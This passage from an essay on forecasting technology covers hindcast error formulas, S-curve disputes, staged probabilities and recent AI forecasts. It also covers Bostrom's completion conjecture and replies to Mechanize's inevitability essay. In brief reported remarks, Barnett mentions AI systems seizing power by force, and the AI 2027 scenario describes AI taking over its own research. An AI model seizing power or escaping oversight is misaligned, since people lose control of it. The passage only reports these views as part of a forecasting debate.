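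This changed in Europe from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when scientists and craftsmen began to learn more from each other. Comin and colleagues note that engineers built steam engines before anyone understood heat properly, that scientists developed thermodynamics partly by studying those engines, and that food canning contributed to the study of bacteria. Explanations then helped inventors improve the original techniques. Mokyr adds two other conditions: enough skilled mechanics to turn ideas into working machines, and a society that tolerates the disruption new machines cause.

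If Mokyr is right, the inventiveness of each person, *g*, has changed over time, whereas Kremer's simple model holds it constant. Kremer allowed for this, and when he left out the most recent decades he found some evidence of a break in about 1800. The shift probably also lowered the rate of loss. A metallurgist who knows what vanadium does in a Damascus blade can look for it in another ore or add it to the steel, which the old smiths could not do.

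## Forecasts of particular technologies

People who forecast a single technology usually have better data than people who estimate world output over ten thousand years. They can collect several decades of data on solar panel prices or computer chip speeds, fit a curve and extend it. This extension relies on the accumulation assumption. A forecaster who extends a falling cost curve to 2040 assumes that firms will still be making the product then, or could at least resume production at the price on the curve.

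### Testing trends on the past

Forecasters can test a method by hindcasting, which means choosing a year in the past, using only the data up to that year and comparing the forecast with what happened next. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. They compared six formulas. Three were simple, and the others were combinations or variants of these:

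- Moore's law, in its general form: cost falls by the same percentage every year.
- Wright's law: cost falls with each doubling of cumulative production.
- Goddard's law: cost depends on how much firms make in a year, so scale matters and past experience does not.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. The two did almost equally well because production of nearly every technology grew exponentially. If output doubles every three years, forecasts based on output and forecasts based on time will be much the same. A formula that combined the two laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

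Nagy and colleagues measured errors on a logarithmic scale, so a forecast of twice the true cost counts as much as a forecast of half the true cost. The square root of the error grew by about 0.025 with each additional year forecast. From data up to 2009, they expected household solar electricity to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The expected error was therefore a factor of two after 11 years and about five after 21.

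Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out why errors grow in this way. Their method has four steps.

1. Each year the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a fixed trend plus a random shock, whose typical size is *K*.
2. The forecaster estimates the trend as the average yearly change over the last *m* years.
3. The forecast starts from the latest cost and applies this trend for τ years.
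4. The expected squared error, in units of *K*², is τ + τ²/*m*.

The τ term accounts for random shocks, which add up and do not reliably cancel out. The τ²/*m* term arises because the forecaster has slightly misjudged the trend and repeats the mistake every year. The table gives the typical error, the square root of this sum, in multiples of *K*.

| Years ahead | With 5 years of past data | With 16 years of past data |
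|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with 6,391 hindcasts of 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large, because an unusually good or bad year tends to be followed by another like it. They corrected the formula for this. More than 11 years ahead, technologies tended to improve slightly more slowly than forecast, though few of the series were long enough to show it. Technologies that improved faster also varied more from year to year, which made them harder to forecast. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest and was the most erratic.

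Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. The corrected formula gives a middle forecast of about 15 cents in 2030, with a 95 per cent range from roughly 2 cents to $1.20. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5 per cent. The same trend implies about 45 cents in 2019. Our World in Data's figure for that year is 38 cents, so the forecast was close after six years, though a little too high.

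Pessimism of this kind is common. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend methods, describes a test on six energy technologies in which both expert judgement and formulas predicted that costs would fall more slowly than they did. Forecasts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades experts underestimated American nuclear costs by a factor of about three.

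*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the forecast errors of Wright's and Moore's laws and finds that in the great majority of cases they have the same sign and a similar size. A forecaster who gets the same answer from both laws has therefore learned little more than from using one.

A smooth trend can also hide uneven progress. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied 1.74 million electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. For 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they looked for years in which the best products improved by at least 26 per cent. About 78 per cent of these bursts of improvement lasted a single year. Adding market data, such as the number of competing manufacturers, to models of 204 capabilities did not improve their forecasts. A trend line may therefore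 forecast progress over the next decade fairly well but progress over the next year poorly.

### What the datasets leave out

Nagy and colleagues included every technology for which they could find at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures. This rule is sensible, but it excludes technologies that people soon abandoned, such as the Saturn V, which flew only from 1967 to 1973. Cullenward, in *Improving the Epistemological Basis for Energy Policy Modeling and Analysis*, objects more generally that most studies of learning curves cover widely adopted technologies, although many more technologies fail than succeed.

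Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, that had not clearly improved. They wanted to study improving technologies, and some of the 13 had only about ten years of data, too few to show a trend. But they judged improvement from the whole series, including the years that each hindcast was meant to predict. A forecaster in 1975 could not have known which technologies would fail to improve. Farmer and Lafond also showed that leaving out a random half of the remaining 53 made little difference. This suggests that their results don't depend much on which successes they included, but it doesn't measure the effect of leaving out failures.

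Even a correct cost forecast may not predict that people will abandon a technology. Farmer and Lafond's data include 22 years of falling prices for black-and-white televisions. Someone who had predicted those prices perfectly would still not have known that viewers would stop buying the sets.

The formulas also assume that knowledge is never lost. Nagy and colleagues note that people often interpret Wright's law to mean that "knowledge accumulates without loss". Cumulative production can never fall, so under Wright's law the cost stays at its last level however long the factory is shut. Yet the makers of Fogbank had to spend years relearning how to make it, and French builders paid heavily at Flamanville because the industry had lost skills. Under Moore's law, the cost keeps falling whether or not anybody makes the product. If its cost had fallen by 10 per cent a year, the F-1 rocket engine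 would have become 98 per cent cheaper between 1973 and 2013, while nobody was building one. Nagy and colleagues could not test such cases, because annual production rarely fell much in their data.

M'Hamdi and Jeong similarly defined the frontier for each capability as the best level that products had reached to date, so it can never go down. This suits a study of advances, but the frontier would stay the same even if every manufacturer withdrew its best components.

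### Exponential curves and S-curves

Forecasters also disagree about which curve to extend. An exponential curve rises by the same percentage each year indefinitely. An S-curve starts in the same way, but its growth slows as it approaches a ceiling. In the usual formula, the logistic curve, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the remaining distance to the ceiling, so a technology at 1 per cent of its ceiling grows at 99 per cent of its early rate, and one at half its ceiling grows at half its early rate.

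Early data fit exponential and logistic curves about equally well. Suppose 1 per cent of households own a device and the number is doubling every year. After five years the exponential forecast is 32 per cent and the logistic forecast is 24 per cent. After ten years they are 1,024 per cent and 91 per cent. Ownership can't pass 100 per cent, so the exponential forecast must be wrong here, but nobody knows the limit for computing speed or the accuracy of a weapon.

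The best-known version of this dispute is between Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, and Theodore Modis, who has fitted S-curves to hundreds of trends. Fisher and Severini (2025) describe their positions in *Making AI Inevitable*. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve. He argues that a new technology takes over before the old one levels off, as new kinds of computer hardware have done, and that together they form "a cascade of S-curves" that grows exponentially. He calls this the law of accelerating returns and extends it back to the Big Bang. It leads him to expect a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s.

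Modis replies that everything subject to competition has limits, and that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one large S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil answers that they disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off.

Both kinds of curve have produced wrong forecasts. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent. Fisher and Severini put American use at about 92 per cent and still rising. Modis had called the figure notional, but this should have been an easy case, because a share of the population has a maximum. The curve had the right shape, but its ceiling was too low. In *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues (2024) found the same weakness in several recent S-curve models, which underestimated how much solar power people would install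 and overestimated the future cost of batteries.

Early in the twentieth century, the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and proposed a general law of acceleration. Fisher and Severini report that he expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Kurzweil and Modis disagree about whether growth levels off, but both assume that it does not reverse. Neither Kurzweil's exponential nor Modis's S-curve can describe supersonic passenger travel, which began in the 1970s, stayed small for 27 years and then fell to zero. Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves also requires people to sustain each technology until its successor is ready. This has happened in computing, which has had a huge market throughout, but crewed Moon landings stopped after Apollo and nothing replaced them.

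### Which disagreements measurement can settle

Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, apply the same questions to AI. They distinguish "transformationalists", who think that AI will soon change society profoundly, from "skeptics", who doubt it. In their view the two sides disagree mainly about history and philosophy, not about the technology. They identify three questions that everyone in the debate has to answer, and they think that science can't prove the answers:

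1. Can people build an intelligence that is not biological, and would they recognise it?
2. How far ahead is it reasonable to predict technology?
3. Will innovation accelerate, continue steadily or stagnate?

They are right that both sides often take the answers for granted. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, wrote in 1983 that he was more certain that machines would transform humanity than of how they would do it. Nick Bostrom rejected that kind of certainty and used surveys of experts instead. But Fisher and Severini point out that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters themselves had run, so the answers may partly reflect the same beliefs.

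Measurement can settle more than Fisher and Severini allow. Researchers can measure whether a machine solves hard problems, though whether it is really intelligent may be a matter of definition. They quote the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will not do better than humans where there is no good information on the desired outcome, because it will mostly learn from what people do. AI's successes in mathematics do not refute this prediction, since mathematicians can check a proof, but researchers can test it by comparing the decisions of AI systems and people once the results are known.

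Hindcasts, which test forecasting methods on past data, show that trend forecasts for technologies in steady production are useful for ten or twenty years, with errors of a known size. Nobody has a comparable test for forecasts a century ahead, because so few data series are long enough.

The question about innovation depends most on history. Anybody can check whether progress has sped up over five years. Over centuries, the answer depends on estimates of early population and income, which are poor enough that economists who study long-run growth disagree. Such disagreements are not only a matter of temperament, because evidence can settle some of them. Historians once believed that Tokugawa Japan had almost no guns, until others counted them in village records. How often societies have lost techniques is also a question of fact, though much of the evidence has rotted.

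The transformationalists have a lighter burden of proof than Fisher and Severini conclude. Fisher and Severini argue that they have to defend all three of their answers at once, but AI could transform society without exponential growth in technology as a whole, if progress in AI alone continued for a few more years. Fisher and Severini also point out that the answers are not fully separate, because companies and governments that believe powerful AI is inevitable will race to build it first. Belief that it is feasible therefore makes it more likely that somebody will pursue it.

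### Multiplying the chances

A forecaster can make such conditions explicit by breaking a forecast into stages. Suppose the question is whether people will be using some new technology in 2050. The chances below are invented, and each is the chance that a stage succeeds if all the earlier stages have succeeded.

| Stage | Chance | A technology that failed at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| It is feasible | 0.9 | Perpetual-motion machines |
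| People pursue it for long enough | 0.8 | Losev's light-emitting diode of 1927 |
| It is affordable | 0.7 | Concorde |
| Governments permit it and people keep it | 0.9 | The Zwentendorf nuclear power station |

The chance of passing all four stages is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.45. The technology is therefore slightly more likely to fail than to succeed, even though it is likely to pass each stage. Somebody who considers only whether it is feasible and affordable gets 0.63, because they assume that people will persist with the technology and keep it.

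Multiplying the probabilities of each step in a technology's development is correct only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, and people find conditional probabilities hard to estimate. If asked how likely a technology is to be affordable, most people would think of technologies in general. But a technology that has already proved feasible and attracted decades of work is probably valuable, and somebody will pay more for it.

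Suppose that half of all candidate technologies are very valuable and certain to pass every stage, while the rest have independent chances of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 of passing the four stages. The averages across all the technologies are then 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, as in the table. The chance of passing all four stages is 1 for the valuable half and about 0.15 for the rest, which averages to 0.58. Multiplying the averages gives only 0.45 because it treats the stages as unrelated. A forecaster who knows only the averages can't narrow the chance further than between 0.3, if no technology fails more than one stage, and 0.7, if every technology that fails any stage also fails at affordability.

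Success at one stage can also make failure at another more likely. For example, a weapon cheap enough for anyone to buy may succeed at the third stage but is more likely than an expensive one to be banned at the fourth.

Forecasts that treat a technology as a chain of required steps also tend to consider only one route to it. If there were three independent ways to provide the same service, each with a 0.45 chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is 0.83. Smeaton, for example, found another way to make cement that sets under water, so builders who could no longer get volcanic ash did not need the Roman recipe. Real alternatives are rarely independent, since a lack of customers or a change in the law can stop all of them, so the combined chance usually lies between 0.45 and 0.83.

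Finally, the result depends on how finely the forecaster divides the question. Ten stages at 0.9 each give 0.35, and people who list ten stages seldom give any of them 0.99. A sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages, and an enthusiast can make it look likely by leaving them out. Small errors also compound. If every probability in the table were 0.1 higher, the result would be 0.72, and if every one were 0.1 lower, it would be 0.27. The method is more useful for finding which stage people disagree about than for producing the final number.

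### Forecasts of AI checked against events

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it too, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen.

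| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
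| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |

The last of these was the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in September 2026 that a computer had checked OpenAI's proof, though Todd notes that formally validating the result could take several years. Todd had given such a result only a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

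Todd attributes his forecasting errors to two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast results halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the scale of the tests. On a logarithmic curve, going from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20.

His first mistake was reasonable. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts improved as they used more years of past data, up to the 16 they could test. Using a long record works well when a trend is stable, but the trend in AI had changed, and anyone who averaged over a long period underestimated its pace. Forecasters cannot know at the time whether a change of pace will last, and averaging over a long period keeps them from extending every brief burst.

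Some forecasts have overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, described AI taking over its own research within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They raised that figure to about 75 per cent in July 2026. Todd puts it at 70 to 90 per cent. He also notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output yet.

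Todd's results are strong evidence against habitually discounting fast trends in AI, but weaker evidence about the long run. Eighteen months is a short horizon, and the change of pace in 2024 could explain many of the misses, so they do not count as separate confirmations. Test scores also cannot exceed 100 per cent, so FrontierMath scores will level off soon whether or not AI progress does.

Trends in AI are weak evidence about whether people keep techniques, because AI companies have spent heavily throughout the period the trends cover, with a growing market and several strong rivals, and techniques rarely disappear under those conditions. Past losses of techniques are no reason to expect a well-funded trend to stop within the next year or two. They matter more for forecasts that run past the point where the money, the customers or the permission might end.

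### How hard the inventions would be

Many people expect AI to speed up every other technology. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, for example, has written that a fast-improving population of AI systems would probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft, or machines that build things molecule by molecule, within a year or two. Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, divide this argument into two claims. The first, which they consider plausible, is that AI would improve very quickly once it automated its own research. The second is that enough such systems could then build these technologies within a few years. Researchers have studied the first claim at length, but hardly anyone has worked out how difficult any particular technology would be to develop.

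Denain and Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, think that economic models cannot forecast particular technologies. A model in which world output grows a hundredfold does not show whether people would have reached the stars or copied a brain into a computer. Comparisons with nature are also weak evidence. Fruit fly populations can double in days, which shows that physical things can multiply quickly but not that factories can.

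They recommend exploratory engineering, which means designing a future technology in enough detail to check it against known physics. They also recommend stating assumptions about how many AI systems are working on the technology and how fast they work. The only public example they found is by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system that robots could build and calculated that it could double in size within weeks.

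One objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligent machine would do. Denain and Ho answer that a forecaster can start by considering a billion AI systems only as good as the best human experts. If those could build a technology within a few years, more capable systems could too. If not, the forecaster has at least found what the disagreement is about. The reasoning is sound, but it gives only a lower limit on what AI could do.

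Another objection is that this kind of work has a poor record. Denain and Ho list some successes but admit that they selected them, and that the record might look far worse if the failed attempts were known. The only way to avoid this selection bias, as with lists of refused technologies, is to collect the designs first and check the results afterwards.

Exploratory engineering deals mainly with the first stage of the chain. An engineer in 1960 could have shown correctly that an airliner could cross the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound. A billion expert assistants might have designed it sooner and for less money, but they could not have lowered the price of fuel in 1973 or persuaded people on the ground to accept the noise.

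## The claim that every possible technology will eventually be built

Showing that a machine is possible does not show that anyone will pay for it or allow it. Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture implies that if research continues indefinitely, high costs and refusals can delay a capability but never prevent it.

### The conjecture and its condition

Bostrom conjectures in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A possible technology is one that the laws of physics and the available materials allow.

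The conjecture is about capabilities, such as crossing an ocean in three hours, not particular machines, such as Concorde. Bostrom thinks people will reach even the capabilities they neglect. They may find an indirect route, or better instruments and understanding may make the direct route easy enough to need very little effort. He compares research to pouring sand into a box. The first piles form where people pour, but if they keep pouring, the whole box fills. He adds that people may obtain a capability and never use it.

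Shorter versions of the conjecture often make a stronger claim. The EA Forum wiki entry *Technological completion conjecture* defines it as the hypothesis that people will obtain every technological capability the laws of physics allow. This definition omits the words "important" and "basic", and without them the claim is almost certainly false. For example, somebody could build a machine that plays one particular tune on one particular set of bottles, but probably nobody ever will.

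Bostrom gives two ways his version could be false. Some capability might be possible but too difficult for people ever to reach. Or people might never develop the only technology that provides some capability, even though they could and research in general continues. Someone could also accept the conjecture but expect research to stop before it is complete, in which case they could not use it to predict which capabilities people will obtain.

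He also argues from history that useful information has tended to accumulate, so each generation has started from a more advanced point than the last. He accepts that some regions have stagnated or regressed for long periods, but calls the overall pattern "unmistakable". This is fair for the world as a whole, since population and output have risen enormously. But growth can still level off, so the pattern is better evidence that people will gain more capabilities than that they will gain all of them.

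Bostrom allows that if human history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might happen elsewhere, or not at all, with invention continuing only slowly. Talk of technological progress conflates five claims, and his argument needs only a version of the fourth, that somebody eventually builds every possible technology.

### What lost techniques can refute

Most recorded losses of technology are not evidence against the conjecture. When Britain lost the potter's wheel, potters elsewhere still used it. Even when a technique is lost everywhere, people usually find another way to do the same thing, as Smeaton did with hydraulic cement.

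The conjecture is also only about whether people will obtain capabilities, not whether they will keep them. On a literal reading, it already holds for landing people on the Moon, although nobody can do that now. Suppose that each century people discover or rediscover ten capabilities and lose 1 per cent of those they have. Once they have 1,000, they lose ten a century too, and the stock stops growing. If 5,000 capabilities were possible, people might eventually obtain every one of them but never have more than 1,000 at once. For predicting what life will be like in the far future, the stock matters more than the list of things people have ever done.

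A permanent end to research would matter more, because it would make the conjecture's condition false. Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into four families, which affect the conjecture differently.

| Future | What it means | What happens to the conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Humanity dies out | Its condition fails |
| Recurrent collapse | Civilisation falls and recovers worldwide, again and again | Research keeps restarting, and the outcome depends on how much each collapse destroys |
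| Plateau | Technology levels off for good, at or somewhat above today's level | Either research has ceased or the conjecture is false |
| Posthumanity | Technology or wealth changes the human condition radically | This is what Bostrom would expect if the conjecture and its condition both hold |

Bostrom quotes high estimates of the risk of human extinction. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance that humanity will not survive the next five centuries at 30 per cent, and the astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century. Bostrom warns that scholars who think the danger is severe may be more likely to write books about it. If these figures are even roughly right, the condition that technological development continues is the most doubtful part of the argument.

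Bostrom thinks a permanent plateau is unlikely. Physics seems to allow much more advanced technology, and people can eventually solve a hard problem if they can divide it into feasible steps. A technical barrier would have to block every route, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI. People might choose to stop, but every country and underground group would have to comply for tens of thousands of years. The mind control or surveillance needed to enforce this might itself transform the human condition. He concedes that a very stable political system with strong surveillance powers could prevent technological progress for a long time.

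### Starting again after each collapse

A simple calculation shows how much collapses could delay a technology. Suppose the technology needs ten centuries of unbroken progress, civilisation has probability *q* of getting through any given century without a collapse, and a collapse resets progress to zero.

1. Let *E*ₖ be the average number of centuries it takes to complete *k* good centuries in a row.
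2. People first need *k* − 1 good centuries in a row, which take *E*ₖ₋₁ on average, and then one more century.
3. With probability 1 − *q* that last century brings a collapse and they start again, so *E*ₖ = *E*ₖ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − *q*)*E*ₖ.
4. Rearranging gives *E*ₖ = (*E*ₖ₋₁ + 1)/*q*. Starting from *E*₀ = 0 and repeating this ten times gives:

average wait = (*q*^(−10) − 1)/(1 − *q*)

At *q* = 0.95 the average wait is about 13 centuries, three more than the minimum of ten. At *q* = 0.5 it is 2,046 centuries, about as long as modern humans have existed. But the average wait is finite for any *q* above zero, so if research always restarts, ten good centuries in a row will eventually occur.

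Few collapses would destroy everything, and the answer depends heavily on how much survives. The table gives the average wait in centuries under three assumptions.

| What each collapse destroys | *q* = 0.95 | *q* = 0.8 | *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the progress of the century in which it happens | 10.5 | 12.5 | 20 |
| That century's progress and one earlier century's | 11 | 16 | 110 |
| All progress | 13 | 42 | 2,046 |

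The amount each collapse destroys hardly matters when collapses are rare, but when they are frequent it determines whether the result is two thousand years or two hundred thousand.

If extinction is possible, people are no longer guaranteed to complete their ten centuries. Suppose that one century in a thousand ends in extinction instead of a collapse, and that each collapse destroys all earlier progress. At *q* = 0.95, people complete the ten centuries with a probability of about 99 per cent. At *q* = 0.5, the probability falls to 33 per cent, because they usually die out first.

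Bostrom notes that every collapse so far has been local, which gives some evidence about *q* for the whole world. If *q* had been 0.95 since farming began about a hundred centuries ago, the chance of avoiding a worldwide collapse would have been 0.6 per cent, so *q* was probably higher. But nuclear weapons have existed for only eighty years, and the long record before them is little help in estimating the risk they add.

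### Whether knowledge would recover

Bostrom finds it hard to imagine a collapse that people survive but that makes it permanently impossible to rebuild civilisation. He offers no historical test, and no direct test is possible because no worldwide collapse has happened. Local recoveries are poor substitutes because they usually depended on neighbours. Visitors retaught the Polar Inuit to make kayaks, and people further south retaught northern Europeans to make brick. Survivors of a worldwide collapse would have no outsiders to learn from. The Tasmanians, who were also isolated, went without bone tools for some 3,500 years.

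Survivors of a modern collapse would have advantages that the Tasmanians lacked. There would probably be far more of them, with millions of printed books and plenty of machines to take apart, and they would know that aeroplanes and antibiotics are possible. But they would lack most of the tacit knowledge that books leave out, and the suppliers that modern factories depend on.

Their prospects also depend on what caused the Industrial Revolution, which historians have not settled. Maas lists several candidates, including easily mined coal, a dense population, basic manufacturing techniques, the printing press, a "culture of improvement" and a long period without war. Books could help restore printing and some of the manufacturing techniques. But miners have already taken much of the coal nearest the surface, so if easily mined coal was essential, a second industrial revolution would be harder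 than the first. Scrap metal and hydroelectric dams might partly make up for the scarcer coal.

People took up farming separately in several parts of the world within a few thousand years, and several societies invented writing independently, so survivors who had lost either would probably regain it. The evidence that industrialisation would happen again is weaker because it began only once. But British methods spread so fast that no other region had time to industrialise independently, so the single origin counts less against a recurrence than it seems to.

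### Eventually, soon and whatever we do

People who discuss the future of a technology often move, without noticing, between claiming that it will arrive eventually, that it will arrive soon, and that it will arrive whatever anyone does.

Nobody can refute the claim that a possible technology will eventually be built, because its defenders can always ask for more time. Bostrom asks people who doubt that a difficult technology will ever arrive whether they doubt it will come in 50 years, in 200 or in 10,000. This is a good question for someone who thinks the technology is impossible, but the answer doesn't help predict whether it will arrive in the next decade.

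Forecasters can be right that a technology will be built but wrong about when. I. J. Good, a British statistician, wrote in 1965 that people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In 1993 Vernor Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Bostrom noted in 2009 that the expected date had moved later by about a year for every year that passed. It has since become earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

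They made this forecast on the assumption of "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so they believe that AI may come soon, but not that it will come whatever people do. The second claim is about cause and effect, and supporting it requires showing that the result would have been much the same if people had chosen differently.

### The Mechanize essay

*The future of AI is already written*, published in October 2025, is a bold defence of this claim by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. It argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses now, including AI that fully replaces human workers. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, whose arrival barriers can only delay. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to join the company and "help accelerate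 the inevitable".

Mechanize needs recruits, and engineers who think the outcome is fixed will have fewer scruples about taking the job. This incentive is a reason to check the evidence carefully, though it does not make the argument wrong.

Much of the evidence for this claim comes from simultaneous invention and convergence. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, and Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain developed jet engines separately in the 1930s. The Aztecs and the Spanish, whose ancestors had been separated for more than 10,000 years, both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Like the list of prehistoric innovations that Kelly used, this comparison leaves out what the two societies did not share.

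Barnett and colleagues also estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, first became available in about 2020, and OpenAI trained the model two years later. They conclude that inventions quickly follow once their prerequisites exist. GPT-4 fits this pattern, but the hourglass was not invented soon after its prerequisites existed.

Proponents of this claim answer two apparent counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. They argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do nearly the same job, while many countries built nuclear weapons, which have no substitute. Human cloning, they say, has been feasible for only one generation and would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They also cite failed bans. Catholic monarchs could not stop the printing press from helping Protestants, British machine designs reached other countries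 despite an export ban, and American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

They conclude only that people cannot forgo technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", which is narrower than their opening claim. It is also much more plausible, and Dafoe's argument about competition between societies supports it. But neither their three failed bans nor Maas's list of restraints shows how often attempts at restraint succeed.

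### Replies to Mechanize

In *Technocalvinism*, a guest post for the Cosmos Institute, Luke Drago compares the essay to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. Drago has a stake in the answer too, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, another technology company, and wants AI that helps people work instead of replacing them.

Drago points out that the Aztecs made wheeled toys but no carts, although they could have used handcarts. The Incas loaded llamas but never had them pull wheeled vehicles. He argues that saying these societies would have adopted the cart given more time makes the theory impossible to refute. He finds the same problem in the narrower claim, because its defenders can call a technology's advantages decisive if it appears and small if people give it up.

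This is a strong objection to the essay, but defenders could meet it by listing in advance which technologies offer overwhelming advantages and then checking if they are built. People would dispute whether human cloning belongs on the list. A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that cloning could produce millions of people with the gifts of great mathematicians, which would be an immense advantage, though a slow one.

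Drago also cites ancient technologies that were lost, though these support his argument less than he thinks. He believes Roman concrete was lost for nearly two thousand years, but hot mixing, a technique used to make it, never died out. The Antikythera mechanism is a better example of a lost technology.

His best evidence is solar power. Governments subsidised it for decades before it could compete with coal, because they wanted a cleaner alternative. This is an example of differential technological development, which means speeding up helpful or protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The solar case shows that people can change when technologies arrive and in what order, but not that they can stop one for good. Barnett and colleagues could reply that somebody would have made cheap solar panels later anyway.

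Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, raised a different objection on LessWrong. He argued that Barnett and colleagues assume humanity will always be as badly coordinated as it is now. People are building better ways to coordinate, he said, and a better-coordinated civilisation could choose its path. He also suggested that people who stake their careers on automation will find it hard to see that they have a choice. Another commenter answered that the founders held similar views before they started the company. Barnett replied that his views had changed somewhat. He said he wants faster progress because it will bring medical advances that could save billions of lives, and he does not think a pause would do much to prevent AI systems from seizing power by force.

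If Barnett is right about that, he has a good reason to hurry, but that reason doesn't depend on inevitability. Several people in the discussion pointed out that an inevitable event may still go better if it happens later. One commenter gave China's monopoly on silk as an example of successful control. From about 100 BC until some time between AD 200 and 600, people further west badly wanted silk but could not learn how to make it. Barnett and colleagues could count this as only a delay, since the technique eventually spread, but for the people alive at the time, a delay of several centuries had the same effect as a ban.

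Another objection is that small events can have very large effects. *human agency at stake*, a LessWrong post about the exchange, describes a critic who holds that the paths of technology diverge instead of converging. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. If he had reported an attack and a nuclear war had followed, the next century of technology would have looked very different. Bostrom's conjecture could still hold in that case because it allows any amount of delay, but the Mechanize version could not, because it claims that technologies arrive in a fixed order and without long delays.

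### Whether premodern cases count

Arguments from Aztec toys and Greek gears invite the reply that such societies had no modern markets or organised science, so they can't show what modern people would do. Maas calls this the "no true Scotland" argument, after the habit of protecting a generalisation by declaring that every exception is not a real example. He considers several tests that might separate true technological civilisations from the rest and finds fault with all of them:

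- *Monuments, roads and armies.* If historians define civilisations by the technologies they had, it is circular to conclude that all civilisations converged on those technologies.
- *Lasting art.* This excludes people who built in wood. In the second century the Kushans, near modern Peshawar, built wooden towers more than 400 feet high, which later burned down.
- *Good treatment of their people.* Many oppressive societies had important techniques.
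- *Survival against rivals.* This brings in survivorship bias.
- *Contribution to the Industrial Revolution.* Historians disagree about its causes, so they can't say which earlier techniques contributed.

Maas concludes that historians should include premodern cases and then decide how much weight each deserves. He agrees that people can learn more from recent societies that resemble their own.

He makes a good case against excluding premodern evidence, but he doesn't show that it deserves as much weight as modern evidence. Heilbroner's contrast between market economies and earlier ones is one reason to give it less. Modern science is another, since researchers in dozens of countries now read the same papers and look for the same things. A profitable machine that any of them could build is unlikely to go unbuilt for a thousand years, as the hourglass did.

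Modern societies still lose capabilities. Supersonic airliners, crewed Moon landings and the nuclear warhead material Fogbank all lapsed in countries with competitive markets and excellent scientists. But the losses seem to be shorter than they once were. Americans recovered Fogbank within about a decade, whereas Britain went without the potter's wheel for almost 300 years. None of the modern losses happened during a worldwide collapse, so premodern societies are the only evidence of what isolated survivors would remember.

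### The AI companies' proposals of November 2026

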